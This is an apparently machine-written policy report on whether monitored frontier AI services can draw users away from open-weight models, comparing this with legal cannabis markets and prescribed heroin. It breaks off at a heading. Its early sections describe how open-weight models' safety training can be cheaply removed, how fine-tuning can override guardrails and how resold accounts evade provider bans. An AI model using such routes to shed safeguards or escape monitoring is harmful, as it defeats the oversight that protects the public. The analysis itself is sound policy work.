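# Can sanctioned frontier AI access draw users away from uncontrolled open-weight models?

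## What it means for one supply of AI to displace another

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, reach users in two ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their best models on machines they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run. A company that runs a model for its customers can monitor how they use it and stop serving them, but a developer has no such control over people who run downloaded copies on their own computers.

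One proposed way to reduce unmonitored AI use is to make monitored services better, cheaper or more permissive, which should lead fewer people to use downloaded models. Governments have tried this approach with cannabis, heroin and gambling, and the film and music industries have tried it against piracy. Whether it works for AI depends on how success is defined, and the most obvious measures give conflicting results.

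### Weights, and who controls them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. Finding good values for the weights is expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was guided by over 100 experts. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

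An open-weight model is one whose developer has put this file up for download. People often call such models "open source", but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) keeps that term for releases that also include the training data and code, which few do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases met the usual standard for disclosing data.

A developer that keeps its weights private sells access to its model as a service. Every request passes through machines that the developer or a partner runs, so the developer can log it. By default, OpenAI keeps records of API activity, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. A developer can also refuse certain requests, by training the model to decline them or by blocking them with separate software. It can suspend customers. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts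 in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It can also withdraw a model. In June 2026, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

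These powers have gaps. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of the abuse logs, although it still retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It has also announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to strengthen safeguards for such customers while their data stays under their control. Some services let customers fine-tune a closed model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can override the model's guardrails even though the weights never leave the company.

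Publishing the weights permanently gives up all of these powers over the published model, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Hugging Face, the main library of open models, can take a file down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But anyone who has already saved the file can upload it somewhere else. A company that hosts a closed model can also fix a flaw once for everybody, while people with downloaded copies get the fix only if they choose to install it.

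An open-weight model's refusals do not reliably last either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. An open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses requests is commonly called "uncensored".

The Chinese developer Z.AI, which wrote the risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages for this reason. It first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then offered access over the internet, and finally released the weights. Until that last step, Z.AI could have stopped or reversed the process.

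### Four ways to use a model

Two arrangements fall between a closed service and a model on a laptop. Control depends on who can see a request and who can cut the user off.

| Way of using a model | Who runs the model | Who can see and refuse requests | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer or its partner | The operator | The operator closes the account or withdraws the model |
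| Hosted open-weight service | Any company with the hardware | That company, if it chooses to | The host closes the account, and the user tries another host |
| Local use | The user, on owned or rented machines | No model provider | Loss of the hardware or the rental |
| Resold account | The developer or its partner | The operator, which sees the reseller as its customer | The operator closes the account, and the reseller opens another |

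For the customer, a hosted open-weight service works much like a closed one. They send text to a company's servers and pay by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that any such remote interface allows monitoring, rate limits and blocking. But a customer blocked by one host can go to another, because other companies can offer the identical model. Hosts also vary in how closely they monitor use, so this kind of use falls on the border between the monitored and unmonitored supply.

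Local use includes running a model on the user's own premises or installing it on a rented machine in a data centre. The best models are expensive to run this way. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of the server. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of chips. Renting avoids the upfront cost. A much smaller model, trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model, could run on a personal computer.

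Tse and colleagues infer that the misuse risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and retrain them. But they add that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download.

Resold accounts are a different kind of leak. A reseller opens accounts with a closed service, or gets hold of another customer's access key, and sells the use of them to people the service has banned or whose country it does not serve. The operator still receives the requests and can refuse them, but it no longer knows who is making them, so suspending accounts is much less effective.

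### How far the black-market comparison goes

Open-weight models are lawful in most places, so the phrase "black market" fits them badly, though it comes naturally for the outside supply of cannabis, heroin, unlicensed betting and pirated films. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reviews the rules of the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom as of July 2025. It describes duties on developers and service providers, some of them voluntary, but no general ban on publishing or running weights. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in a 2024 review that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

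Most of the use seems to be lawful too, although nobody can count what happens on private machines. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. But *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) reports that researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls, and that hundreds had no guardrails. This is only weak evidence about the proportion of use that is lawful, because the researchers could count only the servers they could find, and removing a guardrail is not in itself a crime or a harm.

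A fall in use outside the sanctioned supply may bring less benefit when that use was already legal. A cannabis buyer who switches from a dealer to a licensed shop removes an illegal sale, but a hospital that replaces its local model with a closed service doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. The hospital also loses some control over its patients' data.

A dealer who loses enough customers may quit, but a published model file can stay available even if nobody uses it. Some companies supply both kinds of model. OpenAI and Google, for example, sell closed models and have also published open-weight ones. Of the four ways to use a model, buying a resold account is the closest to a black market, because it involves sellers, buyers and a supplier who forbids the trade.

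### Displacement as a causal claim

Sanctioned access means using a model through a service whose operator can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. A change to that service displaces uncontrolled open-weight models if people use those models less than they would have without the change. Nobody can directly observe how much people would have used them in that case.

Write S for sanctioned use and O for outside use. A subscript 1 marks the world in which the sanctioned supply opened or improved, and a subscript 0 marks the same period in a world where it did not. Four quantities follow:

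- displacement = O₀ − O₁
- displacement ratio = (O₀ − O₁) ÷ (S₁ − S₀)
- channelisation = S₁ ÷ (S₁ + O₁)
- market expansion = (S₁ − S₀) − (O₀ − O₁)

Displacement is the amount of outside use that the sanctioned supply removed. The ratio divides this amount by the sanctioned use gained. Channelisation, a term from gambling regulation, is the sanctioned share of the whole market. Market expansion is the sanctioned use that did not replace outside use. The last formula assumes that one unit of sanctioned use substitutes for one unit of outside use, and that displacement is not negative. Only channelisation has no subscript 0 in its formula, so it can be calculated by measuring the two supplies today, but for the same reason it provides no information about cause.

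Suppose people use 100 units of a product a month, all from the outside supply. A year after a legal supply opens, legal use is 150 units a month and outside use is 90. Assume outside use would have stayed at 100 without the legal supply. Channelisation is 150 ÷ 240, or 62.5%, so most of the market is now legal, but outside use fell by only 10%. The displacement ratio is 10 ÷ 150, or 0.067, which means fifteen units of new legal use for every outside unit removed. The other 140 units of legal use are market expansion.

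In another market, legal use might reach only 50 units while outside use falls from 100 to 50. Channelisation is lower there, at 50%, but the displacement ratio is 1. Someone who wanted to shrink the outside supply would much prefer this result, even though it ranks second by channelisation rate.

The displacement estimate also depends on the assumption about what would have happened without the legal supply. With the same observed figures of 150 and 90, displacement is 40 units and the ratio is 0.27 if outside use had been growing and would have reached 130. If outside use had been falling and would have reached 80, displacement is minus 10, meaning that the legal supply increased the outside use it was meant to replace, perhaps by introducing the product to people who then looked for a cheaper source. All three assumptions fit the same before-and-after data.

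New open-weight models arrive every few months and would probably have attracted more users whatever the closed services did, so open-weight use could rise every year even while sanctioned access was displacing a lot of it. Researchers can try to estimate how much open-weight use there would have been without sanctioned access by comparing similar places that opened a legal supply at different times, or by giving access to some people at random and tracking use among those with and without it. If a sanctioned service suddenly shuts down and outside use jumps, the service had probably been displacing some of that use.

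### Counting users, spending or volume

"Use" has so far meant units of something, and the choice of unit can reverse a conclusion when a few people account for most consumption. For example, an outside market might have 100 customers. Ninety are light users who each buy one unit a month at $2, and ten are heavy users who each buy 91 units a month at a bulk price of $1 per unit. Total monthly volume is 1,000 units and total spending is $1,090. The table shows the loss to the outside supply in two cases, assuming that customers who leave stop buying from it entirely.

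| Who moves to the legal supply | Fall in outside users | Fall in outside volume | Fall in outside spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 light users | 60% | 6% | 11% |
| 5 heavy users | 5% | 46% | 42% |

A survey that asks people where they usually buy would show a large shift when 60 light users move, and the five heavy users would barely affect the result. Sales data would show the opposite. Both measures are valid, but the survey counts buyers while sales data measure how much they buy, so a study that reports only one leaves the other unknown.

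Each unit of measurement has its own limitation when applied to AI. Counts of users can miss displacement because many people use both supplies. Half of the developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey used both open and closed models, and a developer who moves nine-tenths of their work to a closed service still counts as a user of open models.

Spending understates use of the cheaper supply. Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a capability index and cost 30% as much. If customers bought equal numbers of tokens from each, the open model would receive only 23% of the money, and local use would not count as spending on models. Tokens come closest to measuring volume, but only services record them centrally. Nobody adds up the tokens that people generate on their own machines, although a displacement policy is meant to reduce that number.

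### What a sanctioned supplier can change

Six factors could move users from an outside supply to a sanctioned one: price, convenience, how much the supplier allows, privacy, enforcement against the outside supply, and quality. The combination differed among the older markets.

Price is the most familiar way for one supply of AI to displace another. Open weights are free to download, but running them means paying for chips and electricity or paying a host, so a closed service competes against those costs. Hosts can also raise their prices. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first such increase for an open model.

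Closed services are more convenient than local models. A person who runs a model locally has to install it, maintain it and have a computer with enough memory, while a user of a closed service needs only an account. Mozilla's survey found that open models reached production (live use in a product or business) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributed the gap more to the tools around the models than to the models themselves.

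What a service allows is harder to adjust. An operator can relax refusals for everyone, or offer vetted access, which relaxes them only for people whose identity or work it has checked. Either change makes the service more attractive to users whom refusals drove away, but it also supplies some of what the refusals were meant to withhold. If vetted accounts leak to other people, the operator also serves customers it never approved.

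Privacy conflicts with monitoring even more directly. The NTIA listed, as one benefit of open weights, that people can use them without sharing data with third parties. A closed service can promise to keep less data, as OpenAI does for approved customers, but this limits what it can learn about misuse. A service that attracted every privacy-minded user by monitoring nobody would have high channelisation but very little control.

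Enforcement makes the outside supply harder to get. For AI, this could mean taking uncensored models off download sites or imposing legal duties on hosts. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. When a government opens a legal supply and cracks down on the illegal one in the same year, it is hard to tell which change made users switch.

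That leaves quality, where the closed services lead by about three months. The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which takes the best open-weight model's score on a common index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, or about six months.

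Any such figure depends on when it is measured. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until another open model improves on it. Other estimates for 2026 are close. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January, and Mozilla calculated 4.4 months. Barry reports a longer lag in hacking ability, of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

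The gap is wider for many local users, because they cannot run the largest open models. On the index Mozilla used in September, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

Even so, a lead in quality attracts only users whose work needs it. Mozilla estimated where the lead matters from tests by METR, an organisation that rates models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. Open and closed models could both do tasks of under eight hours and neither could do tasks of over twelve, so closed models had an advantage only on tasks in between. Mozilla estimated that open models would be able to do those about four months later. Newer models will have raised both limits. A user whose tasks all fall below the lower limit gains little from the better model, so a closed service has to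 attract them through price, convenience or something else.

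## Legal cannabis in Canada, California, Uruguay and Germany

Canada offers the best evidence on whether a legal supply can take customers from an illegal one. It legalised cannabis nationally on a single date, made shrinking the illegal market an explicit aim, and has surveyed users every year since. California, Uruguay and Germany also legalised cannabis but made it harder to get legally than Canada did, through local bans, registration or a lack of shops. In all three, most of the market stayed outside the legal supply.

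### How Canada's legal market grew

Canada's Cannabis Act came into force on 17 October 2018. Its main aims, according to Statistics Canada's *Research to Insights*, were to keep cannabis from young people and profits from criminals, and to give adults a quality-controlled supply. The federal government regulates production, and the provinces regulate sales. Most provinces let private companies run the shops, but Quebec and three Atlantic provinces chose government stores. Adults can also buy online, and outside Quebec they can grow their own, although Manitoba banned this until May 2025.

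The spending figures in the table are sums of Statistics Canada's quarterly estimates and include medical cannabis from licensed producers in legal spending. The last two columns come from Health Canada's *Canadian Cannabis Survey 2024*, in which users reported where they usually get their cannabis.

| Year | Legal spending (C$ billion) | Illegal spending (C$ billion) | Legal share of spending | Usually buy from a legal seller | Usually buy from an illegal seller |
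|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.76 | 4.98 | 13% | not asked | 28% |
| 2019 | 1.91 | 4.07 | 32% | 37% | 16% |
| 2020 | 3.43 | 3.23 | 52% | 54% | 9% |
| 2021 | 4.72 | 2.82 | 63% | 64% | 6% |
| 2022 | 5.47 | 2.42 | 69% | 69% | 4% |
| 2023 | 2.90 (first half) | 1.15 (first half) | 72% | 73% | 3% |
| 2024 | | | | 72% | 3% |

Legal sellers took more than half of spending within about two years, and most of the shift had happened by 2022. The biggest change in the survey was in the share of users who got cannabis from friends and family, which fell from 60% in 2018 to 15% in 2024. Some of those friends had presumably bought it from dealers, so the illegal market supplied more users in 2018 than the 28% who named an illegal seller.

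For the same reason, the 3% in 2024 understates the size of the illegal market. When Health Canada asked how often people used legal sources, 67% said always, but 17% said rarely or never. The Government of British Columbia's *B.C. Cannabis Legal Market Strategy* (2026) cites a provincial survey in which about 30% of users still bought at least some cannabis from illicit shops, websites or dealers.

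Estimates of the legal share of spending differ too. *Transitions to legal cannabis markets* used a 2022 survey of 5,656 users and put the share at 78%, while Statistics Canada's figures for that year put it at about 69%. Health Canada's respondents in 2024 reported spending about C$53 a month on legal cannabis and C$8 on illegal, a legal share of 87%. People may under-report illegal purchases in surveys, so the 69% estimate is safer to use.

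The newest data suggest that the shift to legal sellers has stalled. Legal sales still grew by 6.1% to C$5.5 billion in the 2024/25 fiscal year, according to Statistics Canada's *Canada’s cannabis business since legalization* (2026). But the share of users who usually buy legally did not rise between 2023 and 2024, and The Marijuana Herald's *Canada’s Marijuana Industry Contributed $10.9 Billion to GDP in October* reports some growth in the unlicensed sector in 2025. In June 2026 the Cannabis Council of Canada, which lobbied for licensed producers, suspended operations, blaming financial pressure, complex regulations and a "highly active" illicit market (Armstrong, 2026, *National cannabis organization suspends operations, citing active illegal market*).

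### Displacement and growth in total use

The legal share reached 72% partly because the whole market grew. In the second quarter of 2018, before legalisation, Canadians spent C$1,254 million on illegal cannabis and C$147 million on licensed medical cannabis. In the same quarter of 2023, they spent C$570 million on illegal cannabis and C$1,501 million on legal cannabis.

If illegal spending would have stayed level without the new law, the law displaced C$684 million of it a quarter. Legal spending rose by C$1,354 million a quarter, so under this assumption the displacement ratio is 0.51 and about half of the new legal spending was market expansion.

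The true ratio may be higher, because cannabis use was already rising before legalization. According to Statistics Canada, 10.6% of people aged 15 or older used it in 2013 and 14.8% in 2017. If illegal spending would have grown by a fifth by 2023 without legalization, displacement is C$935 million and the ratio is 0.69.

For the same reason, it is uncertain how much of the growth in use was caused by legalisation. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction (CCSA) estimates that the share of people using cannabis rose from just over 21% in 2017 to nearly 29% in 2023, or about 1.3 percentage points a year. But CCSA's *New Data Shows 40% More Canadians Using Cannabis* (2026) also describes this as the continuation of a rise that began by 2008. In Statistics Canada's series, the share rose by about one point a year between 2013 and 2017. The two series use different methods, so the small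 acceleration after 2017 may not be real.

Statistics Canada found no increase in cannabis use among people aged 15 to 17, whom the law was meant to protect. In Health Canada's survey, the share of users who consume cannabis daily fell slightly, from 19% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. Total use also seems to have stopped growing. In Health Canada's *Canadian Substance Use Survey*, it was about the same in 2025 as in 2023, and it fell among people aged 15 to 24.

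Canada legalised cannabis nationwide at once, which left no part of the country for comparison. The United States has legalised it state by state, which allows a better comparison. *How Consumers Transition Between Illicit and Legal Cannabis Markets* surveyed a national panel three times and compared the change in Ohio, which had just legalised recreational cannabis, with the change elsewhere. Legalisation raised the share of cannabis that people got from legal sources by about 5.3 percentage points in the short run. The effect is modest, but Canada's legal share also took years to grow.

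### The price gap

Legal cannabis in Canada began at a price disadvantage. In surveys from 2019 to 2021, close to half of users said it cost more than illegal cannabis and only about one in ten said it cost less, according to *Consumer perceptions of legal cannabis products in Canada, 2019–2021*. The share who said it cost more fell over those years.

Actual prices fell too, in most provinces, in the first two years. *The implementation and public health impacts of cannabis legalization in Canada* suggests that legal growers could work on a larger scale and more efficiently than illegal ones, and passed some of the savings on to customers. Quebec's government stores charged much less than shops in other provinces from the start.

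The psychologists Michael Amlung, James MacKillop and colleagues tested how much the price gap matters in two experiments published in 2019, one with nearly 300 cannabis users in Ontario and the other with more than 700 in the United States. Participants said how much legal and illegal cannabis they would buy at a series of rising prices, both when only one was available and when they could buy either. The researchers then measured how sharply demand for one fell as its price rose, and how much the availability of the other changed that.

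Legal and illegal cannabis were substitutes, but not equal ones. *Characteristics that influence purchase choice for cannabis products*, a systematic review, reports that when legal cannabis was available, people were more sensitive to the price of illegal cannabis and gave up on it at a lower price. The availability of illegal cannabis did not significantly change how sensitive they were to the price of legal cannabis. *High stakes* (Hebert, Boehnke and Joshi, 2026) reports that in the American experiment, legal cannabis affected demand for illegal cannabis more than nine times as much as illegal cannabis affected demand for legal cannabis. At similar prices, participants wanted 2 to 4.5 grams more of the legal product.

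This asymmetry favours a legal seller. Many buyers prefer the legal product, so it can win them without being cheaper, though it will lose some if it becomes much more expensive. But the purchases were hypothetical. Participants didn't have to travel to a shop or leave a dealer they trusted, and they may have given the answer that sounded more respectable.

Illegal sellers can respond to legal competition by cutting their prices, which keeps some customers who would otherwise leave. Hebert and colleagues collected about 15,000 prices that anonymous buyers had posted on a website between 2018 and 2024. The median price of illegal cannabis was $7.10 a gram in US states with recreational shops and $8.90 in states without them. In states that had legalised recreational use but where no shops had opened, the median was $10.00. Competition from shops is a plausible reason for the lower prices,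 although states with shops may have had more illegal growers to begin with.

### Shops

Canada's legal cannabis shops opened unevenly, creating something close to a natural experiment. The country had 182 legal stores at the end of 2018, 1,445 two years later and more than 3,300 by early 2023. Ontario had only 24 in September 2019 and 1,042 two years later.

*Proximity to Legal Cannabis Stores in Canada and Use of Cannabis Sources* (Wadsworth, Driezen and colleagues, 2023) compared the distance from each person's postal code to the nearest legal shop with where that person had obtained cannabis in the past year. It used surveys of 15,311 cannabis users from 2019 to 2021 and adjusted for province, year, age, income and other differences. The median distance fell from 6.8 km to 1.5 km in two years.

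People within 3 km of a legal cannabis shop had 31% higher odds of buying from one than people at least 10 km away. Living 3 to 10 km away made no clear difference. Living near a shop had no detectable effect on whether people used dealers, illegal shops or illegal websites. People near a shop were less likely to grow their own cannabis or order from a legal website, so part of the shops' gain came from other legal sources.

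This result weakens the idea that more shops automatically mean less illegal trade, but it doesn't refute it. Wadsworth and colleagues measured whether someone had used a dealer in the past year, so a person who went from buying weekly to buying once would still be counted as having used one. Private companies also choose where to open shops, so shops may cluster where demand for both legal and illegal cannabis is high.

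The share of respondents who used dealers fell from 29% in 2019 to 20% in 2021. The decline remained after adjusting for distance to a shop, so shops opening nearby do not fully explain it. Lower prices, better products and greater familiarity with the legal market could each have contributed.

Comparisons between provinces suggest that adding shops has diminishing returns. In 2021 Alberta had 18.7 shops per 100,000 people aged 15 or older, and Quebec had 0.8. Compared with users in Quebec, users in Alberta had 1.6 times the odds of buying from a legal store and about half the odds of buying from an illegal one. That difference is real but small, given that Alberta had 23 times Quebec's density of shops. Ontario had ten times Quebec's density, yet its users were less likely than Quebec's to buy from legal stores and more likely to buy from illegal ones. Quebec's low prices may have made up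 for its lack of shops, and Ontario had opened most of its stores only recently.

Quebec offers only weak evidence for the argument that having few shops limits growth in total use. According to the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Québec Cannabis Survey*, 17% of people there used cannabis in 2025, up from 14% in 2018. Health Canada's survey shows a similar proportional rise for the whole country, also about a fifth, from 22% in 2018 to 26% in 2024. Quebec still has much lower use than most provinces, but it did before legalisation too.

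### Edibles and vapes

For the first year, Canada's legal shops could sell dried and fresh cannabis, oil, plants and seeds, but no edibles or vaping extracts. Users who wanted those had to make them or buy them illegally. The government allowed them from 17 October 2019, and Statistics Canada credits the wider range with helping the legal industry compete.

The timing makes that effect hard to isolate. Legal non-medical spending rose from C$457 million in the last quarter of 2019 to C$919 million a year later, but the number of shops also doubled over the same period. Spending had grown even faster before the new products arrived, more than doubling between the first and third quarters of 2019.

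Tastes have moved towards the newer products. Health Canada found that the share of users who consumed edibles rose from 41% in 2018 to 55% in 2024, and the share who used vape pens rose from 16% to 37%. The share who used dried flower fell from 82% to 63%. A legal market that sold only flower and oil would miss much of today's demand. But edibles and vapes may appeal to people who would never have smoked cannabis, so some of their sales probably expand the market.

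### Did enforcement or falling prices do the work?

Police statistics give little support to the idea that illegal sales fell because police pursued sellers harder, rather than because legal shops took their customers. Statistics Canada reports that police recorded 136 cannabis offences per 100,000 people in 2017 and 28 in 2022. Most of that drop reflects the legalisation of possession, which had made up 81% of offences in 2016. Excluding possession, police recorded about 10,700 offences in 2016 and 9,500 in 2022, and about three-quarters of the 2022 offences were for illegal import or export.

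These numbers are inconclusive, because recorded offences depend on both police effort and the amount of crime. Still, a crackdown strong enough to halve illegal spending should have shown up in them. Retailers don't describe such a crackdown either. Ontario announced plans for tougher measures in 2026, and legal sellers asked why they had taken eight years, according to Global News' *‘They buy because it’s easy’*. The Marijuana Herald's *Canada’s Legal Cannabis Industry Reaches $9.2 Billion in GDP Contribution* reports that unlicensed shops have kept spreading in several provinces. Many are on First Nations reserve land, and others have opened in Toronto and Ottawa.

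Falling prices are a stronger objection, because if dealers charge less, spending on illegal cannabis falls even when people buy the same amount. Illegal spending fell by 55% between the second quarters of 2018 and 2023, so dealers would have had to cut prices by 55% to explain the whole decline. In Hebert and colleagues' data, median illegal prices in the United States fell by about 30% between 2018 and 2024, in states with and without recreational shops. If Canadian dealers cut their prices by as much, the quantity they sold fell by about 35%.

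That is well below 55%, but still a substantial decline at a time when more people were using cannabis. The surveys of users support it, since a fall in prices can't explain why fewer people name a dealer as their usual source. The fall in legal prices isn't a rival explanation, because it is one way a legal supply displaces an illegal one.

### Who still buys illegally

Legal shops can't lawfully sell to users below the minimum age, however good their prices or products are. The minimum is 18 in Alberta, 21 in Quebec and 19 in the other provinces. In Health Canada's 2024 survey, 41% of users aged 16 to 19 usually bought from a legal seller, compared with about 75% of older users. Most of the other teenagers relied on friends and family, and 5% usually bought from an illegal seller.

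Frequent users are the other important group. Wadsworth and colleagues found that people who used cannabis daily or almost daily had six times the odds of buying from a dealer as people who used it less than once a month, and nearly nine times the odds of using an illegal website. They also had almost three times the odds of using a legal store, so many of them buy from both. A small saving per gram matters more to someone who buys a lot. People who found it easy to make ends meet were less likely to use a dealer than people who found it very difficult.

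Health Canada asked cannabis users what most influenced where they usually bought it. Convenience came first at 30%, followed by price at 23% and a safe supply at 22%. Another 14% named strength. Canada limits a package of edibles to 10 milligrams of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, but illegal sellers ignore the limit. Most of the buyers surveyed buy legally, so the results can't show how much each reason matters to people who still buy from dealers.

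Other people may buy illegally without knowing it. A customer who believes an illicit shop is licensed has no reason to switch, however good the legal alternative is. A third of Canadians told Health Canada that they did not know how to identify a legal shop, and 56% could not identify a legal website. British Columbia has made public education part of its strategy for that reason.

### Taxes and local bans in California

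California's recreational shops opened in January 2018, ten months before Canada's, but the state let cities and counties ban them. Wadsworth and colleagues note that 61% still banned them in September 2022, although people there could have legal cannabis delivered. California also charged a 15% excise tax at the till, on top of sales taxes and, in many places, local cannabis taxes. Until mid-2022, it taxed growers as well.

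California's legal market stayed much smaller than Canada's relative to total demand. In a 2025 study commissioned by the state's Department of Cannabis Control, the consultancy ERA Economics estimated that licensed sellers supplied about two-fifths of the cannabis Californians consumed, and that unlicensed growers produced about eight times as much as licensed ones. Most of the unlicensed crop left the state, so no change to California's shops could have displaced it.

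Price is an obvious possible explanation. Hebert and colleagues cite a finding that legal flower in California cost 11% more than unlicensed flower in 2019, but in their own California figures, which start in 2020, legal flower was cheaper on average. They also found legal flower cheaper in Colorado and Michigan, and illegal flower cheaper in Massachusetts, Illinois, Maine and Connecticut, most of which opened their shops later. These comparisons are rough because the illegal prices come from anonymous posts, which became scarce after 2020, and because states differ in whether their official prices include tax.

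If legal flower really is cheaper in California, its lower price has not won it most of the market. Local bans probably explain part of this. Xing and Shi (2024), in *Cannabis consumers' preferences for legal and illegal cannabis*, offered 963 users in legal states a series of choices between a licensed shop and an illegal dealer. People were more likely to choose the shop when it was closer, when its products were better and when a laboratory had tested them. A local ban makes licensed shops farther away for a whole city. But the Canadian evidence on distance suggests that lifting a ban would increase legal purchases by more than it reduced illegal ones.

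California raised its excise tax to 19% in July 2025 and returned it to 15% that October, after the industry complained that the increase would drive customers to illegal sellers. Three months is too short to show much about the higher rate's effect.

### Registration in Uruguay

Uruguay legalised first, in 2013, and kept the tightest control over buyers. Residents who want legal cannabis have to register with the state and choose one of three sources: growing up to six plants, joining a growers' club of 15 to 45 members, or buying up to 40 grams a month from a pharmacy. Tourists can't register.

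Uruguay's pharmacies began selling cannabis in July 2017 and checked customers' fingerprints against the register. The price, about US$1.30 a gram, was not the obstacle, but pharmacies offered only two varieties, each with about 2% THC. Few pharmacies took part, partly because banks threatened to close the accounts of businesses that sold cannabis. Those that took part often ran out. Years later, the regulator still estimated that the legal system directly reached well under half of users.

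*Cannabis consumption patterns among frequent consumers in Uruguay* (Boidi, Queirolo and Cruz, 2016) surveyed 294 frequent users in and around Montevideo about a year after the law took effect. Most supported the new system, but many were reluctant to register, and illegal sources still predominated. Pharmacy sales had not yet begun, so weak products and shortages at pharmacies cannot explain that reluctance.

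It is harder to say how many users registration alone kept away in later years, because Uruguay's legal cannabis was also weak and its supply patchy. The country began introducing stronger varieties in 2022 and kept the register. Users of vetted AI access must also identify themselves, but they get a less restricted product in return, whereas registered Uruguayans got weaker cannabis than dealers sold.

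### Home growing and clubs in Germany

Germany's law of April 2024 lets adults carry up to 25 grams of cannabis and grow three plants at home. Since July 2024 they have also been able to join non-profit growing associations of up to 500 members, which may give each member up to 50 grams a month. There are no legal shops, so an occasional user has to tend plants for months, join an association or find another source.

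The clubs have been slow to gain a share of the market because they need a licence, suitable premises and time to grow a first crop. In the first interim report of the official evaluation, published in September 2025, researchers led from the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf estimated that clubs met less than 0.1% of German demand in 2024. That year included only the clubs' first six months, so the figure reflects their late start as well as their restrictive design.

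Medical cannabis grew much faster. The same law took it off the list of narcotics, which made it easier to prescribe, and online services began issuing prescriptions after little more than a questionnaire. Imports rose from about 32 tonnes in 2023 to about 72 tonnes in 2024. Many of the new customers were probably recreational users, for whom online pharmacies were the closest thing to a legal shop. In 2025 the government proposed requiring an in-person consultation before a first prescription.

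Home growing can displace dealers without giving the state any control over use. A German who grows three plants instead of buying from a dealer has left the illegal market, but nobody records what they grow or checks its strength. Running an open-weight model at home is similarly unmonitored.

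## Prescribed heroin and its effect on the street market

Heroin-assisted treatment supplies pharmaceutical heroin to people who have kept using street heroin despite other treatment. Randomised trials show that the treatment greatly reduces these patients' use of street heroin, but there is much less evidence that it shrinks the street market. Staff in Germany's heroin clinics watch every injection, but British Columbia let patients take prescribed opioids home, and some of those drugs ended up on the illegal market.

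### A day at the clinic

The usual treatment for heroin addiction is methadone, a long-acting opioid that patients take by mouth once a day to prevent withdrawal. Some patients keep injecting street heroin anyway. King's College London's *Injectable 'medical' heroin leads to larger reductions in street heroin use* (2010) estimates that at least 5–10% of people addicted to heroin do not benefit from conventional treatment.

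Switzerland opened its heroin clinics in 1994. According to Killias and Aebi's *The Impact of Heroin Prescription on Heroin Markets in Switzerland*, patients had to be at least 20 years old, have used heroin daily for at least two years, show damage to their health or social life, and have failed conventional treatment at least twice. Those admitted had used heroin for ten years on average, and 87% had a criminal record.

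Patients come to the clinic two or three times a day and inject a dose, typically about 200 milligrams, in front of a nurse or doctor. They can't take any heroin away. If they miss a visit or need something to last the night, they get methadone. *New heroin-assisted treatment* (Strang, Groshkova and Metrebian, 2012), a review for the European Union's drugs agency, puts the cost at €12,700 to €20,400 per patient per year, compared with €1,600 to €3,500 for methadone. Heroin treatment costs more largely because the clinics need staff for long hours every day of the year. Savings on courts and prisons made up for the extra cost.

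Supervision also protects patients, because injected heroin can stop their breathing. In the German trial, doctors linked 58 serious medical incidents to the prescribed heroin, and 41 of them happened within minutes of an injection.

The Swiss adapted the idea from Britain, where doctors had long prescribed heroin for patients to take home. In the 1960s a government committee concluded that overprescribing by a few doctors was contributing to a rise in heroin use. A 1967 law restricted heroin prescribing to doctors licensed to do it. Swiss experts who visited a British clinic in the early 1990s decided to adopt heroin prescribing without take-home doses.

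### Effects on patients' street heroin use

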